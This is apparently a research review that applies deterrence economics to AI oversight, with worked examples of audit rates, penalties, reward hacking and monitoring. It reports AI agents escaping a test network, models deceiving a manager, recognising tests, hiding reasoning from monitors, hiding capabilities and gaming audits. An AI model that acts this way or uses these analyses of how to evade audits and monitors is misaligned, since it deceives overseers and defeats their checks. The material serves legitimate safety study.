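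Suppose every factory in the baseline example has filters costing 60, but owners differ in their aversion to lying, which is equivalent to a loss spread evenly between 0 and 100. The regulator still audits 10% of reports. With no penalty beyond the loss of the permit, 47% of factories fake. At a penalty of 300, 24% do, and at 605 none do. Without the aversion, all of them would fake at any penalty below 605. The model with identical owners therefore overestimates both the amount of fraud under weak enforcement and the effect of the last small increase that brings the penalty to 605.

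Laboratory studies also show that people don't weigh probabilities as standard expected utility theory assumes. Eide replaced that theory with one in which people can give small probabilities too much or too little weight, and found that the models of crime still predicted the same directions of change. A regulator can therefore rely on the models' prediction that more detection will reduce fraud, but it needs data from its own field to know by how much.

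A regulator using these models would need to estimate the chance that misreporting is caught and punished, which can differ greatly from the audit rate. In Indonesia, auditors could seldom prove theft, so the audit rate overstates the risk of punishment, and a regulator that relied on it would expect too little fraud. In Denmark, computers can check most income without an audit, so the audit rate understates the risk, and the regulator would expect far too much fraud.

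## Which parameters change when the agent is an AI system?

A regulator must take a factory's interest in money as given and can only estimate how often it will catch fraud. An AI developer has more control because it writes the reward that shapes the system's behaviour, can run the same system thousands of times, and can read what the system writes. Each of these abilities changes a parameter of the baseline model, but not always in a way that makes faking less attractive.

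### Penalties in training and in deployment

A language model can face a penalty during training or deployment. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the developer scores the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. During deployment, the model does real work and usually doesn't change, so a penalty can affect its behaviour only if the model takes into account that someone might check.

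In training, a penalty works even if the model knows nothing about it. Suppose a model fakes its result with probability x and otherwise does the work. A simple training algorithm called policy gradient changes the log-odds of faking, on average, in proportion to

x(1 − x) × (average reward for faking − average reward for doing the work).

The bracketed term is the comparison that the factory made for itself. If the rewards match the factory's payoffs, the baseline condition, p(d − a)(B + F) ≥ c − k, also determines whether training makes faking less common, even if the model calculates nothing.

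The factor x(1 − x) has no counterpart in the factory's decision. It makes training 250 times slower to change a habit that appears once in 1,000 attempts than one that appears in half of them. The penalty for faking, however large, has no effect on a model that never fakes during training.

Audits must also catch some fakes before the penalty can have an effect. If a model fakes 100 times and the audit probability is 1%, there is a 45% chance that audits expose none of the fakes, and training will then only have rewarded faking. At an audit probability of 10%, that chance is about one in 4,000. A factory owner can respond to a fine of 6,951 after reading about it in the law, but a training algorithm responds only to penalties imposed during training. Replacing audits with Becker's rare, heavy penalties is therefore riskier in training than it is with people.

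Researchers disagree about how far deterrence theory applies to an AI system. Agarwal and colleagues use the theory's language as a description of what training makes more likely. In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that a trained model seeks reward, though Turner doesn't rule it out. Turner argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and so leaves the model with certain dispositions. A model penalised in training for caught fakes might learn to avoid faking altogether, to avoid it only on tasks resembling those in training, or to fake in ways the auditors missed, and it could do any of these without pursuing reward.

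On both views, a penalty in training can reduce faking, but the views differ on the effect of announcing a heavier penalty in deployment. If the model weighs consequences, the announcement should reduce faking at once, as it would for the factory. If the model only has dispositions, the announcement has an effect only if training happened to make the model respond to such announcements.

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, describe a limit of training that applies on either view. Their example is an email agent that must never disclose private messages. An agent that never discloses them and one that discloses them only when nobody reviews its traffic receive the same scores, because training can score only what somebody observes. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as whether simpler behaviour is easier to learn. Baum and colleagues take no position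 on that, and their argument doesn't require the model to have hidden goals.

They also argue that repeated rounds of training select for behaviour that escapes detection. Suppose a model has 100 ways of faking. In each round, developers have an 80% chance of catching each of the first 90 and a 10% chance of catching each of the other ten, and training removes every one they catch. After three rounds about eight remain, and seven of those are hard to catch. Training has removed most of the ways of faking, but the developers' checks would usually miss those that are left.

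The argument is weaker if the developer waits until tasks are finished and then scores only a random sample of them. Baum and colleagues assume that a model can predict, better than chance, which of its actions will count, but nothing in a task can reveal whether it will be in a random sample drawn later. The developer must still be able to trust its records of what the model did.

### How large a penalty can be

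Limited liability caps what people and firms can lose. Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that this cap need not apply to an AI agent, because the provider writes the agent's objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes. But a provider may set no penalty, so that an agent caught faking scores zero and loses only the prize.

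With F = 0, the regulator in the running example must audit about 71% of reports to make improving as attractive as faking. For a factory whose filters cost 110, no audit rate is high enough, because faking is worth 95 − 80p, which is still 15 when the regulator audits every report, while an honest poor report is worth nothing. A coding agent is in the same position if its task has no solution but a fake could pass the tests. Gans and Holden show that when stopping earns nothing and an agent that is caught loses only the reward, a costless unauthorised attempt is never worse than stopping.

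Paying factories that honestly report a failure can solve this problem. If the regulator audits every report, a payment of 15 makes honesty as good as faking for the factory with expensive filters. But the payment must stay below 38, or factories with cheap filters will take it instead of installing them. At an audit rate of 85%, the payment must be between 27 and 38, and at 71% no payment meets both conditions.

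The upper limit matters because a capable agent can pretend to be incapable. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds its theory on the asymmetry that an AI agent can hide a capability it has but can't fake one it lacks.

Tests that mark every answer can also encourage misreporting if they charge nothing for mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1, while "I don't know" is worth zero. They propose that a test should announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability q can then expect

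q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if q is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points, and a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 on average by answering. The answer key already checks every answer, so more checking would not discourage guesses. The penalty has to do that.

A large penalty written into the reward may have little effect, because some training algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable. This restores a kind of limited liability. If clipping reduced the penalty in the factory example to 100, the regulator would have to audit 35% of reports, however large a penalty it had specified.

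A legal penalty affects behaviour less directly when the agent is an AI system. Kolt (2026), a law article on AI agents, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. An earlier version, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), quotes the view that a legal penalty deters a robot only if the robot's algorithm includes the cost of the penalty. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* makes the same point about incentives in general. In its experiment with two models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success, whereas changing the resources available for each task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%. The experiment measured success rather than honesty, so it is only indirect evidence about deterrence.

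### Auditing many copies of one model

Human reviewers may not be able to keep up with AI systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not cause severe harm by secretly working against the company. According to the review, oversight of AI may not be as strong as oversight of employees, because review capacity is unlikely to grow with output and people check less as they come to trust a system. If reviewers can check 100 reports and output grows from 1,000 reports to 10,000, the audit probability falls from 10% to 1%, and the penalty needed to make improving as attractive as faking rises from 605 to 6,951.

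An audit of one copy of a model also provides evidence about the others. If copies of a model carry out 500 tasks and the audit probability is 1%, there is a 99.3% chance of at least one audit. If the model fakes every task and an audit detects faked work 80% of the time, there is a 98% chance that at least one audit exposes it.

This helps only if the penalty applies to the policy, the behaviour that all the copies share. If the developer withholds only the prize for the task it audited, the other 499 fakes still earn theirs. If the developer instead retrains or withdraws the model the first time it catches a fake, a model that always fakes will last 125 tasks on average.

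The penalty for the policy must still be large, because 500 fakes save 27,500. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, an honest model has a 9.5% chance of failing at least one audit in 500 tasks. If the developer acts only after two failed audits, the chance of acting against an honest model is 0.5%, and the developer still catches 91% of models that always fake. But a model that fakes only one task in ten has a 33% chance of being caught at least once and a 6% chance of being caught at least twice.

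### Agents that cannot tell a test from real work

Developers can also reset a model's memory and test it again, which a regulator cannot do with a factory. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) work out how much this helps a developer that cannot impose penalties.

In this model, an AI agent either shares the developer's aims or is misaligned. The developer runs N tests and deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. Once deployed, a misaligned agent gains R if it misbehaves and loses 1 if it behaves well. It gets nothing if the developer rejects it. If it can recognise the tests, it will behave well in all of them and misbehave after deployment, so the tests have no effect.

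Now suppose that tests and real work look identical and the agent remembers none of its earlier turns. It must then behave well with the same probability g every time, and its expected payoff is

gᴺ[(1 − g)R − g].

The agent's best choice is to pass each of N tests with probability g = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)], where R is higher when the agent gains more from misbehaving in deployment. If R is 1, the agent passes a single test 25% of the time but passes all of five tests only 1.3% of the time. An agent with a higher R takes more care to pass. If R is 9, it passes all of five tests 24% of the time, all of ten tests 13% of the time and all of 50 tests 0.2% of the time.

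If good behaviour is valuable enough, the developer may prefer to deploy even a misaligned agent that usually behaves well. When R is 9, the agent is willing to behave well up to 90% of the time to get deployed. The developer can get close to this rate by running many tests and accepting any agent that behaves well in just under 90% of them.

This arrangement depends on commitment. If the developer expects even misaligned agents to behave well 90% of the time, it may want to deploy them whatever the tests show, and an agent that foresaw this would always misbehave. The developer can screen out misaligned agents without commitment if the agent can't remember its earlier turns. If the agent can remember them, the developer might run a random number of tests to keep it unsure when they end, but Chen and colleagues show that such tests are useless without commitment, because an agent that has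 passed the largest possible number of tests knows that the next task is real.

Screening still works if the agent has clues about which tasks are real, as long as every clue sometimes appears in tests too. But the proof lets the number of tests grow without limit, and a developer might need a great many. If a clue appears in all real tasks but in only 1% of tests, the developer needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance that the clue appears in at least one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading models are starting to reliably show awareness of their situation in experiments, which lets them behave differently in tests than in deployment.

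### Agents that tamper with the evidence

Gans and Holden study an agent that knows the probability of an audit and can conceal what it did, for instance by rewriting a record of its commands. For each method of concealment, they calculate the audit probability that would deter misconduct. That probability equals the net gain from misconduct divided by the product of the penalty and the rate at which audits still detect the misconduct despite the concealment.

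In the factory example, suppose the penalty is 1,000, so a caught faker loses 1,100 in total, and auditors never raise false alarms:

| Method | Cost of hiding | Detection rate | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake openly | 0 | 80% | 6.3% |
| Forge supporting records | 10 | 30% | 13.6% |
| Erase the evidence | 20 | 0% | no rate is enough |

If the factory can't erase the evidence, the regulator must audit 13.6% of reports to deter faking, or far fewer if it can raise the penalty. If the factory can erase all the evidence for 20, no audit rate or penalty deters it, because faking saves 55. The regulator must then make erasure cost more than 55, protect the records, or reduce the gain from faking.

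Random audits fail in a different way if the agent can find out beforehand which tasks the auditor has picked. If it can learn this for 5, it will fake only the unaudited tasks, which is profitable whenever 55(1 − p) is greater than 5. The regulator must therefore audit at least 91% of reports, however heavy the penalty. Gans and Holden prove that such a minimum exists in their model too, so reconnaissance most undermines schemes that combine rare audits with severe penalties. The simplest defence is to choose the tasks to audit only after the agent has finished them.

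Gans and Holden apply these conditions to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke out of their restricted network and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had to find answer strings by exploiting particular software weaknesses. Many had already obtained the strings by unauthorised means. They expected a check on how they had done so, although OpenAI's grader made none, and kept attacking other systems to find a way around it.

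According to Gans and Holden, the expected penalty was disqualification, which could take away at most an agent's credit for the task, and OpenAI's models had never solved most of the tasks the agents discussed. An unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse than giving up. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, so better records alone would not have deterred them.

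*Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies theories of crime to AI incidents, disagrees that such cases show deterrence. Classical deterrence requires the agent to anticipate punishment, and the paper finds no instance of this in its record. It finds only partial signs that models respond to the possibility of being watched. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) adds that agents that see others attack for days without consequence should lower their estimate of the risk, so a threat of detection wears off unless some detection is real and visible.

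### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives an auditor evidence that an auditor of a factory would not have. *Truthgate* (2026) cites earlier work in which a monitor that read this reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. If the regulator's detection rate improved by as much, the penalty needed to make improving as attractive as faking would fall from about 848 to about 491. But that earlier work also found that with too much training against the monitor, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

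*Deviant Machines* warns that penalties in training may teach evasion unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from the signals they monitor. A developer could, for example, penalise only the fakes that its tests expose and never use the reasoning monitor in training. Some fakes would go unpunished, but this would not train the model to evade the monitor.

Even so, written reasoning may become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) interviewed researchers and concluded that many properties current oversight relies on are likely to degrade. In late 2026 it reported that leading models were increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning. Anthropic, another developer, has begun to use monitors that read a model's internal activity, though its researchers don't yet trust them as the main safeguard.

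Developers can also use AI systems as auditors, but copies of one model may miss the same things, so a second copy may catch little that the first missed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of different people.

### What happens to the costs of working and faking

For a model in training, the main drawback of honest work is that it may fail, not that it requires buying filters. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, and a fake passes the ordinary tests with probability f. Before any audit, honest work earns sB on average and faking earns fB. The cost of effort, c, then corresponds to (1 − s)B, and the cost of faking, k, to (1 − f)B. With a prize of 100, filters that cost 60 are equivalent to a task the model can solve 40% of the time, and a faking cost of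 5 is equivalent to a fake that passes 95% of the time.

The saving from faking, c − k, is then (f − s)B. Greater capability raises both s and f, so the saving can rise or fall. If s rises from 40% to 70% and f from 95% to 100%, the saving falls from 55 to 30, and the penalty needed to make improving as attractive as faking falls from 605 to about 285. If instead s rises from 40% to 50% and f from 50% to 90%, the saving rises from 10 to 40, and the penalty from about 28 to about 413.

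Only measurement can settle which case is more common. Where fakes already work nearly every time, greater capability can raise their success rate (f) only slightly, so it should mostly favour honest work. Developers may cancel this benefit by giving more capable models harder tasks, which keeps the success rate of honest work (s) low.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of automating work to fall faster than the cost of verifying it. In the inspection game, the share of agents that fake equals the cost of an audit divided by the value of a catch. If an audit still cost 10, but cheaper automation led to many small tasks and reduced the value of a catch from 40 to 20, the share of agents that fake would double from 25% to 50%.

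### Work that nobody measures

An agent can also score well by neglecting whatever the developer doesn't measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of unmeasured tasks to AI. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities of its work, and the developer measures K of them. Quality i is worth wᵢ to the developer, but the agent acts as if it were worth

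λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the developer measures it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ otherwise.

Here rᵢ is the reward for the quality, and λ is the extent to which rewards, rather than the developer's own aims, drive the agent's behaviour.

For example, suppose the work has two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The developer measures only one and rewards it at its true worth. If λ is 0.5, the agent devotes 80% of its effort to the measured quality, and the work loses 5% of its potential value. If λ is 0.9, the agent devotes 99% of its effort to the measured quality, and the work loses 23%.

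Wang and Huang propose predicting such problems before deployment with a "distortion index", which is the agent's weight on a quality divided by the quality's true worth. They state that the agent does too much of a measured quality if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1, but this is wrong. If λ is 0.5 and the reward in the example falls to 0.8, the measured quality has an index of 0.9 but receives 76% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%, because the other quality's index is even lower. The index also depends on λ, which Wang and Huang would estimate by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. That estimate could be misleading if the model recognises when it is being evaluated.

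They argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, such as web browsers and databases. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer that can afford five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with ten tools but only 10% with 100. As the number of tools grows, coverage approaches zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of that number.

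Wang and Huang argue that spending grows more slowly than this, but they give no data. They also assume that a constant share of tool pairs interact. If each tool instead interacts with only five others, 100 tools create 350 qualities, and the same 500 checks are more than enough.

Nor does falling coverage always do more damage, as they claim. Their proof relies on an earlier result which shows that some loss exists, but not that it grows as coverage falls. Extending the example to many equally valuable qualities, with λ at 0.9, gives these losses:

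| Share of qualities measured | Loss if the reward for each measured quality is fixed | Loss if the total reward is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 4% |
| 50% | 23% | 26% |
| 10% | 42% | 65% |
| 1% | 23% | 89% |

If the reward for each quality is fixed, the loss eventually shrinks as the developer measures fewer qualities. The agent uses all its effort in this model, and when the developer measures almost nothing, most of that effort goes to unmeasured qualities in the right proportions. The loss would keep growing if the developer concentrated the same total reward on fewer qualities, but Wang and Huang don't assume this.

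They also reject judging the work with a single overall score, arguing that one number can measure only one quality. But their own equations imply that a score equal to the true value of the work would reward every quality in proportion to its worth and cause no distortion. Real scores fall short of this, but the distortion depends on which qualities they leave out, not on how many numbers the developer uses.

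Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will devote part of its effort to making its work harder to evaluate, because further improvement brings diminishing returns. Greater capability could then make the developer worse off. They give only a partial argument for this.

### Errors that grow through selection

A developer can end up with an inflated result even if no model deceives anyone. Suppose it generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will be about 35 points above average, but half of that lead will be error, so the chosen answer will be only about 18 points better than average. Choosing by true quality would give an answer about 25 points better than average.

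In general, the share of the winner's lead that comes from error is

variance of error / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the standard deviation of quality is 5 instead of 10, half that of error, then error makes up 80% of the lead. A penalty for falsification can't correct this because nobody has falsified anything, but an independent second score can, because its errors are unrelated to which answer won.

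When a model keeps trying until a reviewer accepts its answer, a larger share of accepted answers is wrong on harder tasks. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If it is right only 10% of the time, about 65% are wrong. The wrong answers that get through are those the reviewer couldn't recognise, which is why *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that mistakes will concentrate where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Training on accepted answers would make such mistakes more common.

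The table compares an AI agent with a person or firm:

| Parameter | Change for an AI agent | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty F in training | Can be much larger, but is sometimes zero | Strong that zero penalties reward guessing; weak on very large penalties |
| Penalty F in deployment | Matters only if the model responds to expected consequences | Disputed |
| Audit probability p in tests | Higher, because tests are easy to repeat | Strong, but less useful if models recognise tests |
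| Audit probability p in real work | Lower if output outgrows review | Plausible, with little measurement |
| Detection rate d | Higher while reasoning is readable, lower if models hide it | Moderate, from a few kinds of cheating |
| False-alarm rate a | Unclear for one audit, but alarms accumulate across copies | Follows from arithmetic |
| Cost of effort c | Lower for a given task, though tasks may get harder | Strong for a given task |
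| Cost of faking k | Probably lower | Moderate; the net effect on c − k is unknown |
| Error in the selected result | Larger when the developer chooses among more attempts | Strong, if errors are random |

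## How do AI systems behave when audits, penalties and task difficulty vary?

Researchers can set the exact audit rate and penalty an AI system faces and keep everything else about the system the same, which no study of factories or villages could do. Some train a model under a particular audit rate and penalty, then examine what it has learned. Others describe the audits and penalties in a trained model's instructions and record what it does.

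In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the only direct test in training of Becker's equivalence, under which a rare heavy fine deters as well as a frequent light one. They trained small chat models under three combinations of audit rate and fine, all with the same expected fine.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

Developers often train a chat model using a reward model, a second model that scores each answer. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, but it learns imperfectly. Training then pushes the chat model towards high scores, whether or not its answers improve.

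Researchers call the score used in training the proxy reward. To find out what training has actually achieved, they compare the proxy reward with a more trustworthy score, the gold reward. For the gold reward, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, while the chat models and the proxies had only 1 to 2 billion. In the factory example, the proxy reward corresponds to the reported emissions and the gold reward to the true emissions.

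They put both scores on a common scale, measured in standard deviations, and call the difference between them rent:

ρ = proxy reward − gold reward.

Economists use the word for income that a firm gets by exploiting the rules instead of producing something. A "capture index" gives the share of the apparent improvement that isn't real:

capture index = 1 − (rise in gold reward / rise in proxy reward).

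If training raises the proxy reward by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4. Without audits, the index ended between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the chat model and the proxy. In one run, the gold reward stopped rising after 370 of 600 training steps, while the proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward hardly fell afterwards, which the researchers attribute to a standard penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

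Better proxies were exploited less. In a separate test, the researchers generated 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one the proxy scored highest. The capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs of answers and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. Proxies built from the same family of models as the chat model scored its answers about 0.1 standard deviations higher than other proxies did, but they were not exploited more during training.

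### The same expected fine at three audit rates

In the audit experiment, an answer that escaped an audit earned its proxy reward. An audited answer earned

gold reward − F × max(0, ρ − τ).

The audit therefore takes back all the rent, like a tax authority collecting unpaid tax, and adds a fine on any rent above a tolerance τ. The researchers set τ so that nine out of ten answers from the starting model would not be fined.

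Suppose an answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 1, and τ is 0.6. Its rent is 1, of which 0.4 is above the tolerance. The three combinations then give:

| Audit probability p | Fine F | Reward if audited | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | −19 | 1.58 |
| 5% | 20 | −7 | 1.55 |
| 20% | 5 | −1 | 1.40 |

In every row, p × F = 1 and the average fine is 0.4.

Audits feed the gold reward into training, so it is no longer a neutral measure of the result. Two other AI models therefore compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which these judges preferred the trained model's answer.

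| Condition | Share of answers audited | Win rate | Gold reward | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 0.666 | 1.67 | 0.41 |
| Back tax without a fine | 5% | 0.680 | 1.73 | 0.37 |
| F = 50 | 2% | 0.672 | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| F = 20 | 5% | 0.709 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| F = 5 | 20% | 0.714 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 8.2% | 0.731 | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 0.757 | 2.24 | −0.26 |

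With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.065) for each tenfold increase in the audit probability. Under a rule fixed in advance, this counts as evidence that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity, as most research on human offenders also finds.

Under rare, severe audits, the model learned to exploit the proxy less, which halved the capture index, but its answers hardly improved. Judging from the figures, the gain in proxy reward shrank by about a quarter, while the gold reward stayed almost the same. Similarly, a penalty of 1,088 stops a factory with expensive filters from faking but doesn't reduce its emissions.

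Two common remedies did worse than no audits. Penalizing long answers lowered the win rate to 0.604, and scoring each answer by the lower of two proxies lowered it to 0.614.

### Is it certainty, or noise in the training?

Training responds to average rewards, so two schemes with the same average rewards push the model in the same direction on average, even if they combine audit probability and penalty severity differently. The three schemes can therefore differ in their effects only because the back tax is not constant or because the rewards vary randomly.

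Fines vary much more at an audit rate of 2% than at 20%. If an answer's rent exceeds the tolerance by x, the variance of its fine is x²(1 − p)/p, where p is the audit rate. This is 49x² at 2% and 4x² at 20%. Each training step used 512 answers. At the start of training, audits would fine about one answer per step at the 2% rate and about ten at the 20% rate.

The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The lowest score from this comparison was −28.7 at an audit rate of 2%, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. When fines were rare and large, a few answers that happened to be fined therefore dominated each change to the model. Wang and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation. They also didn't rescale the rewards to a standard spread, which would have reduced these extremes, so the result may partly reflect their choice of algorithm.

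The back tax grows with the audit rate because each audited answer loses its whole rent. In the example above, the average loss from audits, including the fine, is 0.42 at the 2% rate and 0.60 at the 20% rate. A factory would respond the same way, because more frequent audits also put its permit at risk more often. The risk-neutral model therefore predicts better results at the 20% rate.

To separate the effect of the back tax from that of the fine, the researchers ran a control with the back tax alone. It raised the win rate by 0.014, a third of the 0.043 gain with both, and they concluded that deterrence explains most of the effect. But they ran this control only at an audit rate of 5%. At 20%, the back tax is four times as large. If its effect grew in proportion, the back tax alone would raise the win rate by 0.056, more than the whole improvement of 0.048 at that audit rate.

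Quality rose unevenly with the audit rate. Going from 2% to 5% added 0.037 to the win rate, while going from 5% to 20% added only 0.005. The three training runs also varied most at 5%. This pattern is at least as consistent with training at 2% being too noisy to work as with a general advantage of certainty. By the gold reward, only the 20% rate was clearly better than no audits.

The advice to audit often and fine mildly still seems sound for this kind of training, because rare fines add noise. But it is little guide to how a capable model would respond to a threat it understood. The models had at most 2 billion parameters, and the audits covered only one pairing of chat model and proxy.

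### Staying just below the threshold

Targeted audits checked an answer whenever the main proxy scored it much higher than a proxy from another model family did. Such a gap suggests that the answer exploits a weakness of one proxy. The researchers chose a threshold that would have audited 5% of the starting model's answers. As training changed the model, the share rose to 8.2%, which would have put a developer who pays for each audit well over a budget set for 5%.

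Targeted audits produced the highest win rate of any partial scheme, but their lead over random audits at 5% was 0.023, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.053, so it may be due to chance. Per thousand audits, targeting raised the win rate by 0.0026 and random audits at 5% raised it by 0.0028. Random audits looked less efficient at 2% and 20%, where they added 0.0010 and 0.0008 per thousand.

An agent that knows the audit threshold can also aim to stay just below it. Tax economists look for "bunching", a cluster of taxpayers who report incomes just below the point where a higher rate or stricter enforcement begins. Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the disagreement between the two proxies. They found 3.7% more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid.

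That is weak evidence of evasion. The interval for the difference, −0.2% to 7.6%, includes zero. If the model had learned to avoid audits on a large scale, the share of answers audited would have fallen below 5% instead of rising.

### Models produce what the reward pays for

The same experiments show that it matters which kinds of false report earn a reward. The researchers asked the models ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and companies, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest model would say it can't verify them.

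| Chat model | Trained against | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves ordinary questions unanswered | Answers ordinary questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | not yet trained with rewards | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama proxy | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | not yet trained with rewards | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% | 30% |
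| Llama | Llama proxy | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Neither proxy could distinguish true answers from false ones. The Qwen proxy scored confident details higher than honest uncertainty, so models trained against it invented more. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up. Models trained against it invented much less, but they also stopped answering questions they could have answered.

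The Llama proxy seems to have rewarded avoiding the question too heavily, like a regulator who pays so much for honest reports of poor results that factories that could have installed filters are tempted not to.

Agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion also went undetected, but it didn't become more common. The proxies scored such answers about the same as correct ones, so training didn't favour them. A weak check on some kind of falsehood therefore leads a model to produce more of it only if the falsehood also gets a higher reward than the honest answer.

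### Audits that fall on honest reports

A poorly aimed audit can make a false report more rewarding. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that must explain which parts of a question influenced their answer. For a hiring question, a model might report a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate's identity, experience and punctuality. The auditor tests a factor by changing it several times and measuring the share of changes that alter the model's answer. The model's penalty is the square of the difference between its report and that share.

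Concentrating tests on the factors that a model reports as important takes fewer queries than testing every factor, but Zhang and colleagues show that it rewards the model for denying that a factor influences it.

Suppose changing a factor alters the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three changes. Three trials can't give a rate of exactly one half, so even a truthful report of 0.5 loses 0.083 on average when audited. A model that reports zero for every factor attracts no audits and loses nothing, so it does better than an honest model, whose reports attract audits that contain errors.

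Such audits check only the factors that a model reports as important, which breaks the earlier rule of checking the claims that are worth faking. A model gains nothing by calling a factor important. It gains by falsely calling one unimportant, and these audits never check those claims.

Rewarding the model for each factor it reports doesn't solve the problem. If it receives a bonus b for every reported factor that the auditor checks, it can gain by reporting a small influence for factors that had none, as long as the square of the reported influence is below b.

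Zhang and colleagues recommend setting aside part of the audit budget for checks that don't depend on the report. In calculations with a simulated agent that always chose the most profitable report, 37% of factors went unreported when audits depended on the reports. With fully independent audits, every report was truthful. Setting aside 10% of the budget for independent audits made about 98% of reports truthful.

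The share needed depends on the case. Suppose all factors have the same influence D, and the auditor tries n changes for each. Honesty then beats reporting zero for everything when the independent share of the budget exceeds

(1 − D) / (nD + 1 − D).

For factors that alter the answer half the time, this is 25% with three changes and 9% with ten. For factors that alter it 90% of the time, it is under 4% with three changes. A small share was enough in the simulation, presumably because most factors almost always or almost never mattered.

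Five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families then chose from a list of possible reports. When the list included each report's expected payoff, the models nearly always hid the factors if audits followed the report and reported truthfully if they didn't. When the models were given only a description of the audit rule and had to work out the payoffs themselves, they adapted much less.

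The result with listed payoffs shows that the models can pick the highest number from a table and are willing to misreport when that gives the highest payoff, but not that they would look for such an opportunity. In longer games with a score after each round, the models' behavior moved in the predicted direction, but the researchers treat this only as a sign of the tendency. More capable models may be better at calculating the payoffs, so an audit rule that is safe today because models don't work out how to exploit it may not stay safe.

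### Telling a model that it may be caught

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn published *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, an early test of whether a trained model responds to the risk of discovery. They had GPT-4 act as a trader for an imaginary firm that needed better results, and gave it an illegal inside tip. It often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. When the researchers varied how likely discovery seemed, the model generally traded on the tip less often when the risk was higher. The test used one invented story, so it couldn't show how strongly models respond in general.

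In a later experiment by Bańka and Chudziak, a trader run by GPT-4.1 proposed trades to a risk manager, who audited 30% of them. In the baseline case, the trader gained 1 for an approved trade and lost 2 for a failed audit. If every audit exposes a lie and all reports take equal effort, lying about a bad trade brings an expected gain of 0.7 and an expected loss of 0.6, for a net gain of 0.1. Doubling the penalty to 4 raises the expected loss to 1.2, so lying produces a net loss.

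A trader that acted only on these payoffs would therefore switch from always lying to never lying. But the share of failed audits fell only from 20% to 17%. When the researchers instead raised the gain to 2 and cut the penalty to 1, which should have made lying much more attractive, the share stayed at 20%. They interpret the fall to 17% as greater compliance, but it may be chance. Another set of runs at the same audit rate, with full checks of every claim, had a failure rate of 26%. Some failed audits may also reflect mistakes rather than lies.

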